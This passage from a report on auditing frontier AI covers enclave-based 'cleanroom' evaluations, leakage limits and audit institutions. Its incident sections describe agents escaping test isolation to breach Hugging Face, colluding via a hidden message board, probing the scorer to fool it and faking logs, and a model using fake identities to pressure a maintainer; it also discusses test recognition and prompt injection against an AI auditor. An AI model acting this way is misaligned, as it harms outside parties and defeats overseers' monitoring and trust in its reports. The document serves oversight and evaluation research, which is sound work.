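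Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge several gaps in what outsiders could verify. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it with open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Outsiders could read the source of the enclave's operating system but couldn't reproduce the exact build. Google made the model and owned the machine, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report on the machine's software. The pilot is good evidence that organisations will agree to put real secrets into an enclave, but weaker evidence that the enclave would have kept the questions from a hostile developer.

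The pilot also provides little evidence about speed. Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it themselves. They consider human work the main bottleneck, particularly legal agreements and code review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those organisations have put in place.

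Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help test very advanced models. If a model tampered with its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would require further checks while the test runs, because an ordinary measurement covers the software only as it starts.

### How much a result can reveal

Any result that leaves the cleanroom carries some information about the secrets inside. The number of different results that the filter allows sets an upper limit:

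information released (in bits) ≤ log₂(number of possible results)

A pass-or-fail result has two possible values, so it releases at most one bit. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it releases at most about 10 bits. The table applies the same calculation to more detailed outputs. It assumes answers of 500 tokens, a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, and a model with 100 layers that each produce 16,000 activations per token.

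| What leaves after 1,000 questions | Upper limit | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Whether the model stayed below the limit |
| Score to the nearest 5% | 4.4 bits | Roughly how close it came |
| Exact score | 10 bits | How close it came |
| Right or wrong for each question | 1,000 bits | Which subjects it knows |
| Full answers | 1 MB | Why it failed, and whether the grading was fair |
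| All activations for those answers | 1.6 TB | How it arrived at the answers |

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about 2 TB. No realistic number of test scores can reveal the weights, but a full set of activations is almost as large as the model, so white-box tests need much stricter limits on output than black-box tests.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) points out that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be sensitive. A model's approximate size can be given in a few bits, far less data than the weights themselves, and the time a test takes could hint at it. The filter therefore has to control when results leave as well as what they contain.

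A developer that receives question-by-question results for many versions of a model may be able to work out much of the answer key without seeing the questions. Even overall scores can mislead if the developer chooses which ones to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which one laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best. If 27 equally good models each had a 50% chance of answering any of 1,000 questions correctly, the best would score about three percentage points above the average by luck alone. The parties can reduce both problems by agreeing in advance which run will count, limiting the number of runs, and using fresh questions each time.

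Strict output limits also make results less useful. In the example above, a model with 190 correct answers would pass. But the margin of error is about 24 either way, so the same model might fail on another 1,000 questions of the same kind. Someone who sees only the pass can't tell how close it was, or whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or misunderstood the format.

One compromise is to release a coarse result by default and more detail only in circumstances the parties have agreed on. Another is to let the evaluator read the answers but not the activations. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the full answers themselves. This exposes little about a model already on sale, since any customer can collect its answers. It could expose much more about an unreleased model or one without its usual safety filters.

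### The white-box trial on GLM-5.1

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave with a fixed set of measuring tools, so that evaluators can study a model's internal activity without obtaining its raw weights. A controlled exit limits how much of this information they can take away. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for production, but the measuring tools still need to be built and tested.

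Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried part of a similar design in 2026 with the company Tinfoil. Pour Demain's architecture would let an evaluator:

- copy a model's activations
- change them to see how the answers change
- record which parts of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token
- measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output

For the trial, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips in enclave mode. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies activations while a model runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma published the results on the website of Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform and so has an interest in a good outcome. The weights of GLM-5.1 are public, so the trial tested the technology but not whether a developer would be willing to take part.

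At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 1,488 GB. Eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, so the trial presumably used a compressed version of the model. In a real evaluation, the parties would have to agree on whether the compressed version is close enough to the one customers use.

McCann-Sayles and Verma's table lists times in seconds, with percentages for GLM-5.1 in brackets. The two sets of figures don't match, so the times seem to come from another model, which the article doesn't name.

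| Configuration | Time without enclave mode | Time with enclave mode | Overhead for the unnamed model | Overhead for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Optimisation off, no vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Optimisation off, vllm-lens running | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The article gives GLM-5.1's overhead as 33% to 38%. On this reading of the table, GLM-5.1's overhead was 33.4%, and the 38% figure is for the unnamed model.

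Most of the slowdown comes from switching off an optimisation called CUDA Graphs. A GPU depends on the main processor for its instructions, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. CUDA Graphs records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens inserts small pieces of Python code between the model's layers, and a replayed recording skips them. To copy the activations, the evaluator has to switch off CUDA Graphs, so the main processor must send every instruction separately.

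In enclave mode, the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but encryption slows each exchange with the main processor. For the unnamed model, enclave mode added about 0.05 seconds with the recording on and 0.53 seconds with it off, over ten times as much. The second row of the table shows that this happens even without vllm-lens. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers the evaluator wants to study, but nobody has yet tested this with the tool.

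The percentages exclude a larger slowdown from switching off the recording, which made the unnamed model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave. With both enclave mode and vllm-lens, the model took 4.9 times as long as in normal operation without an enclave. Most of the slowdown from looking inside the model therefore comes from the measuring method, and would also occur in a guarded room. It is easily manageable for a test that runs for a few hours on a few chips.

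### Enclave overheads in other measurements

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also attributes most of the slowdown to data transfer between the processor and the GPU, and reports very little overhead inside the GPU itself. The slowdown is small when the GPU does a lot of work per transfer. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) reports less than 1% extra delay for a model with 32 billion parameters and long inputs.

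The newer Blackwell chips have the same weakness. *The Serialized Bridge*, research from the confidential-computing company Phala, measured a 13% to 27% drop in the amount of text a server produced, and reduced the loss to single digits by changing how the software handles transfers. Nvidia likewise advises giving the GPU more work per instruction. Tinfoil (2026) looked for public measurements and found only one paper on several Hopper chips working together and none on Blackwell. Most available figures come from companies that sell chips or enclave services, so independent tests on large clusters would be valuable.

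### An AI auditor inside the enclave

The "auditor in a box" proposal would put an open-source language model inside an enclave to read, for example, a thousand pages of training logs and judge whether they describe a forbidden experiment. A fixed program can grade multiple-choice answers, but it can't make that kind of judgment. Both sides first write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the instructions to the model, any ordinary code and the permitted output. They then send their encrypted private data to the enclave. The model reads the data, and a simple program releases only the agreed answer, which may be a single yes or no.

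Cankaya describes a similar protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which the AI auditor can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits, however much the auditor reads. An evaluator who could ask unlimited questions could still extract a document piece by piece, so the plan must also limit the number of questions.

The auditor can also make mistakes. For example, it might flag a harmless project because its code name resembles a toxin's name. Under the proposal, the developer could then appeal by sending the enclave a correction or a second question to clear up the misunderstanding. The idea is that a developer who has done nothing wrong will have evidence to prove it. That seems optimistic, since the relevant record may be missing or ambiguous. The parties would still need a person to settle such cases.

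Deliberate deception is a harder problem. The data may contain text that makes the auditor ignore its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Because the model is open, the developer could study a copy in private. The proposed remedies are to choose at random among several models when the audit starts, and to let each side add a detector that the other can't inspect. A prototype runs on Tinfoil's platform, but it lets anyone sign in as either party, and no opponent has seriously tried to break it.

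### Cankaya's sealed evaluation stage

Cankaya's design rechecks samples of network traffic in a sealed environment, which is a version of the air-gapped facility. The computers there are programmable, so they could also run tests on a model.

The sealed stage consists of at least three small clusters in the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters have different chips, software and suppliers, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each cluster has its own air gap, and glass splitters give all of them the same inputs. The verifier's requests arrive through a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, because the sending end has no receiver and the receiving end has no laser.

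Each cluster runs the evaluation separately, and the clusters then compare their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, both sides receive the same short message. If they disagree, nothing leaves the cleanroom and the parties investigate.

Fast AI chips are too complex to inspect fully, so Cankaya splits each cluster into two parts. A small, simple computer sends the inputs to fast commercial AI chips, which do the heavy computing, but it doesn't send them the answer the developer has claimed. A corrupted chip therefore can't copy that answer and has to do the computation to match it. The simple computer compares the two answers itself.

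The verifier's machines handle the developer's weights and customer data, so the sealed stage tolerates much less leakage than the rest of the data centre. Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter. But the whole stage might fit into three server racks, which are far easier to guard than an entire building of them.

CIVET, a precedent from arms control, analyses secret radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. It uses simple hardware and software that the two sides developed together. A frontier model needs much more complex machines, so Cankaya relies on comparing several computers rather than inspecting one.

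Requiring clusters to agree is difficult when tests use long answers, because rounding differences can change the answers. Three honest clusters might count 196, 199 and 203 correct answers, and so disagree about whether the score exceeds a limit of 200. To prevent this, each cluster would have to reproduce the same arithmetic exactly, as in bit-exact replay of a training run. The parties could also treat scores close to the limit as a separate result that leads to a longer test.

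### Testing a model while it is still in training

A test before release comes too late if the concern is theft of the model or its use inside the company. A cleanroom could test checkpoints during training instead. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests combining cleanroom tests with records of training to prove that automated evaluations took place at regular intervals.

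Suppose the developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s for 29 days and agrees to a test after every 10^25 FLOP, or about every three days. Each time it saves a checkpoint, it sends the verifier a fingerprint of it. At each test point, the verifier chooses one of the recent checkpoints, because the developer might pick an earlier or weaker one. The developer copies the chosen checkpoint to the cleanroom, where the program checks the fingerprint before the test begins. The fingerprint also has to match the training transcript, or the developer could submit checkpoints from a different run.

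The parties have to decide whether training stops during the test. Stopping 100,000 chips for one day uses up 2.4 million chip-hours, or 3.5% of the run, so ten stops would add about a third to the chip time the run needs. If training continues, the run advances by about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP during a one-day test, and the model may pass a danger level before the result arrives. One solution is to let training continue but set the alarm threshold well below the level the regulator considers dangerous. A result above the threshold could then trigger a pause while the evaluator does more thorough tests.

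Unfinished models are hard to test because, before the later stages of training, a model mostly continues text and may not answer questions reliably. The evaluator could compare the probabilities the model assigns to right and wrong answers, or briefly fine-tune a copy in the cleanroom to follow instructions. Fine-tuning gives a better idea of what the finished model might do, but it takes more memory and time.

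The cleanroom would also have to be larger than those in the pilots. Storing the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model takes the memory of 25 H100s, and running the model takes more. Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large for a single enclave. A cleanroom for them would need attestation from every server and encrypted links between servers. Trask and colleagues name clusters of servers linked this way as the next step in their work.

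Each of the ten tests also exposes the evaluator's secrets. Reusing the same 1,000 questions would let the developer see how each change in training affected the score. Writing new questions for each test would avoid this, but the evaluator would need 10,000 questions of equal difficulty for the scores to be comparable.

Reading logs at agreed points would reveal things that tests can't, such as whether the developer changed its training data. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could work out which questions to ask and set up an AI auditor to answer them every week. One question might be whether any job recorded as serving customers had changed a model's weights. A yes-or-no answer each week would release at most 52 bits of information a year.

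The developer would have to commit to the logs as it wrote them, so that it couldn't edit them before the audit. The AI auditor would still see only the logs it received, so the evaluator would have to return periodically to check that the auditor was connected to the systems the developer was using, and that the developer hadn't started a new cluster whose logs went elsewhere.

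## What a cleanroom evaluation can show about a model

Suppose the developer's model passes the regulator's test on biological weapons. If the hardware and code worked as intended, the enclave's signed record is strong evidence that the agreed test ran on that model. But the regulator wants to know whether the model is safe to release. The record helps with that only if the test's questions measure the dangerous ability and the model would behave the same way outside the cleanroom.

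How a test is set up can change its result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to insert malicious code into a real person's open-source project. The researchers resumed the task in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test.

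When asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. A cleanroom evaluation could have recorded these models' answers to the direct questions perfectly and still given a misleading impression of how they act.

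### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer could bring one model to the cleanroom and give its customers another. To rule this out, a verifier can compare the fingerprint in the test record with the fingerprint of the weights on the developer's servers. If the servers use enclaves, each server can fingerprint the weights as it loads them and include the fingerprint in its attestation report. The verifier can then check servers at random. A proof system such as FlashProve might also link individual answers to the tested weights.

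Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so an honest developer that compresses its model before serving it would fail the comparison. The cleanroom could repeat the compression and sign both fingerprints, but the evaluator would still have to test the compressed version, because its answers may differ from the original's.

The same model weights can produce different behavior with different instructions and tools. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model broke into computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a customer product instead of a simpler research setup. The test record should therefore also include fingerprints of the instructions, tools and safety filters.

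Training may also continue after the test. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Its *Scheming research* lists assessments of near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and of an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. An early test gives the developer time to fix problems, but new ones can appear later. OpenAI found that one of its models probed its surroundings in unauthorised ways more and more often during part of its training.

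Testing the final weights avoids this problem but may leave little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the non-profit SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities before release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. A developer could allow a long test on a late checkpoint and a shorter one on the final weights, as long as the record shows which results apply to which fingerprint.

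Tests before release also miss models that a developer uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI.

### What a low score means

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on its capabilities. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or other tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability.

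The choice of questions alone can affect the result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Using the same questions for every model understated this ability by up to 0.08. Choosing the best questions for each model from a pool of 20 reduced this error.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios based on the UK AISI incident. Each model received a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. Another AI model simulated the surrounding computer systems, so nothing the tested model did had real effects. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

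| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
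| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5's zero attack rate is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so its attack rate might have been higher in a longer test. The reasons the models gave are only a rough guide, since the models often gave several and some were hard to interpret.

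A faulty test can also make a model look weaker than it is. ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, has 898 tasks. OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score 78%.

Testing one copy of a model may also understate what many copies can do together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents, working as a group, reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

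### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' scores for telling the two kinds apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, the model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 89% of the time. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues didn't examine whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

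A model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may behave better than usual, while one that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because it expects no real consequences. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. Astra's 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack on a real network, although its attacks still broke the rules of its task.

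The concern is the opposite for Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behaviour test in only 2% of samples. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of the test.

Awareness may matter less than this suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But models may recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often.

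In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes what is apparently the same case, in which an outside evaluator declined because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A more secure cleanroom would not have solved that problem, because a model may recognise the style of a test even if it has never seen the questions. But a cleanroom might help evaluators make tests more realistic if developers supplied private customer conversations for them to use without reading.

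### What access to a model's internals adds

UK AISI's researchers could read the models' full chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. They consider this access crucial to understanding the incident. From the models' actions alone, they could not have distinguished models that stopped because of obstacles from models that gave harm as their reason for stopping. But a chain of thought doesn't necessarily show what caused the model's behaviour.

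White-box access could reveal that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a pattern in the model's activations. Li and colleagues cite work that used probes to find signs of evaluation awareness in Meta's Llama 3.3, and other studies that changed models' behaviour by strengthening or suppressing such patterns. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

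An evaluator could use this method in a cleanroom by running each test twice, once normally and once with the pattern suppressed. If the model behaved worse with the pattern suppressed, the normal result would be suspect. If both results were good, the model might be well behaved, or the probe might have missed the relevant pattern. Hua and colleagues could check their method because they had trained the behaviour into the model themselves and so knew what the test should find. Nobody has similar knowledge of a frontier model.

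A probe may also learn to detect writing style instead of awareness. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge transcripts of real use, 11.25% of the variation in the scores came from which model had written the transcript, which should have made no difference. A probe trained on similar examples could be affected in the same way. A change in behaviour after suppression isn't conclusive either, because adjusting activations can affect other abilities.

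### Confining an agent under test

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Testing one requires software, files and sometimes a network, not just a list of questions. A cleanroom's protections for the weights and the questions may not stop an agent from using an allowed connection in an unexpected way.

An enclave can make an agent harder to supervise, because the machine's owner can't see inside. The parties would have to put a monitor in the enclave, agree on which alarms it may send out, and give each side a way to stop the test. Confinement matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where evaluators often switch off safety filters to see the most a model can do.

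In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, then used leaked login credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of its production systems.

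Two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the shared service to communicate, but decided the test didn't need to stop. After an outage, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, made changes and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

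The 198 unsolved tasks contributed to the incident. They make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis thought the agent was exploring what it could do, without trying to cause damage.

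Some agents also tampered with the records of their work. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. In a cleanroom, the grader and the log would have to be kept where the agent can't alter them. Otherwise, the enclave could sign a false result.

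METR's account of the agents' behaviour is independent, with some limits. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact non-public information, although METR reports no important undisclosed redactions. The investigators could not query the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR's scope did not include the missed warnings, the quality of OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, so the evidence on those comes mainly from OpenAI.

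### Other incidents and the changes that followed

The evaluators in the UK AISI incident had deliberately given agents internet access, so the incident was not an escape. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting its malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

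The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the tests within an hour. UK AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Some tasks were misconfigured, so agents wrongly concluded that they could not succeed within the rules. UK AISI investigated the incident itself, Anthropic published a separate analysis, and METR is to review it.

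Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, and other incidents at Anthropic. In one Anthropic case, Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified, so the company's monitor would probably not have flagged those actions in a later review of the records. A monitor inside a cleanroom would therefore need to check an agent's claims against other evidence, such as a list of permitted targets.

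OpenAI has since restricted network access, moved risky tests into more isolated virtual machines and added independent layers of protection. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions across training and testing. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but a known incident is easier to detect than a new one.

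UK AISI now requires evaluators to justify giving agents internet access. It is also introducing live monitoring and checks that agents can complete their tasks by the intended route.

### How repeated tests and training records can help

Evaluators can narrow many of these gaps but not close them completely. Repeating a test makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. If a model attacks in 0.3% of runs, as Mythos 5.1 did in the simulations, 100 independent runs have a 26% chance of showing at least one attack, and 1,000 runs have a 95% chance. A cleanroom makes tests easier to repeat once both sides have approved the code. But if the model recognises every run as a test, more runs will repeat the same error.

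Several evaluators with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot. They could use Li and colleagues' method to find and replace the tests that are easiest to recognise. Finding enough evaluators may be hard, though. NPR quotes an estimate that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

Training records can show whether a developer rewarded the behaviour that evaluators are testing for. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident, it found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for using infrastructure in unauthorised ways. METR wants outside investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder. Järviniemi and colleagues lacked such records, so their explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour remains a hypothesis.

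Records can also show whether the developer trained the model on tasks similar to the test. If it did, a good result is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in new situations. An AI auditor in a cleanroom could search the records for similar tasks without revealing them to the evaluator, but someone has to know what to look for. OpenAI had its training records all along but recognised several of the patterns only after the attack.

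Some evaluators think tests already support useful conclusions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more cautious about its own results, stating that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire when those conditions change. The hypothetical developer's pass could expire if the weights, tools or safety filters changed, or if an incident revealed a behaviour the test had missed. The developer would then have to repeat the cleanroom evaluation before relying on the result again.

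## Who could operate the controls and cleanrooms

If a test result expires whenever the model changes, an evaluator has to repeat the test after each change. Between tests, someone has to maintain the network taps, protect the signing keys and decide what to do when a check fails. Several kinds of organisation could do parts of this work, and each has its own reasons to prefer one result over another.

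### Dividing the work

Operating a mechanism means installing it, holding its keys, choosing the tests, seeing the evidence and acting on the result. Whoever installs a network tap decides which cables it covers, and anyone holding a signing key can make a false record look genuine. An evaluator who can run only the tests the developer chose will miss whatever the developer left out. Reading the evidence exposes trade secrets, so as few people as possible should do it. Acting on a result takes legal authority. An auditor can publish a finding or refuse a certificate, but it can't fine a company or block a release.

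In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the machine and verified the attestation report, while AVERI graded the answers and had no power over what Google did next. With Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs the program, Nvidia sees the readings, and the US Commerce Department enforces the export rules.

The hypothetical developer with a million chips could let its own engineers install the taps while inspectors watched. The developer and the regulator could each hold one of the two keys needed to sign a record. An outside evaluator could choose the tests in secret, and only the regulator could order a pause. A dishonest person in any one of these organisations would then struggle to fake a result alone, although a dispute between two of them could delay the whole process.

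### Six possible operators

| Operator | What it could run | Access and skill | Who pays | Whom it might favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Job logs, internal tests, zero-knowledge proofs | Sees everything and knows its systems best | Itself | Itself |
| Cloud provider | Usage meters, customer checks, taps, rented enclaves | Sees the hardware but usually not the customer's code or data | Its customers | Large customers, or its own AI business |
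| Chip maker | Attestation, meters, licences, location checks | Knows the chip but little about the training | Chip buyers | Its own sales, or its home government |
| Private auditor | Cleanroom tests, log audits, interviews | Skilled at testing, but sees only what the developer or the law allows | Developers, donors or a shared fund | Whoever provides the money or access |
| Government institute | Chip registers, inspections, secret tests | Can have legal powers and classified knowledge | Taxpayers | National companies, or the government of the day |
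| Joint inspectorate | Taps, seals, inspections, sealed evaluation | Sees what the agreement allows and would have to train its staff | Member states | States that fund or staff it |

A cloud provider's conflicts of interest can give it reasons to scrutinise a customer too little or too much. If it reports a large customer to a regulator, it may lose the business. But Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so a rival developer might not want them studying its usage records closely. A chip maker sells to most developers and has less reason to favour one of them, but it has reason to resist any finding that would lead governments to restrict chip sales.

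Private auditors differ in expertise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's governance and internal controls. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in who counts as qualified, but the distinction fits this work because testing a model for dangerous knowledge and reconciling 8.76 billion chip-hours a year require different skills.

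Government institutes can combine secret tests with the power to demand records, but someone also needs to oversee the institutes. For example, when UK AISI's tests went wrong in July 2026, it carried out the first investigation itself.

### What different levels of audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much the auditor must take on trust. The table gives their cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

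| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor can say about hidden training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000 to $600,000 | Nothing, because it relies on the company's statements |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Nothing, though it confirms that the company uses the model it submitted |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | It can detect major hidden runs if the compute accounts are good enough |
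| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | It can detect even relatively small ones |

The rule in the running example concerns undeclared runs, so enforcing it requires at least AAL-3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Both levels depend on the compute accounting that auditors lack at the lower levels.

Money is a smaller obstacle than technology. An audit costing $3 million a year would be 0.01% of the $30 billion price of the developer's chips, though taps and evaluation computers would cost extra. Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer pay for audits at AAL-3. They expect AAL-4 to need government involvement, partly because auditors may need national security information.

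### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to focus on testing finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It calls for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with the same access as employees. In September 2026, Amodei promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

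Anthropic began by giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio has narrower access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

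Two of these exclusions matter for checking compute. An auditor without customer data can compare token counts with sales, but can't see what the supposed customers asked the model to do. And if "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR can't estimate a run's FLOP from the model's size and has to use chip-hours instead.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish but evaluators may need. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training and compute, saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff. This project was separate from the embedded programme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times)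 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, which would have been very hard to establish from outside the company.

METR also used its access to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the risk report understated how fast research was accelerating.

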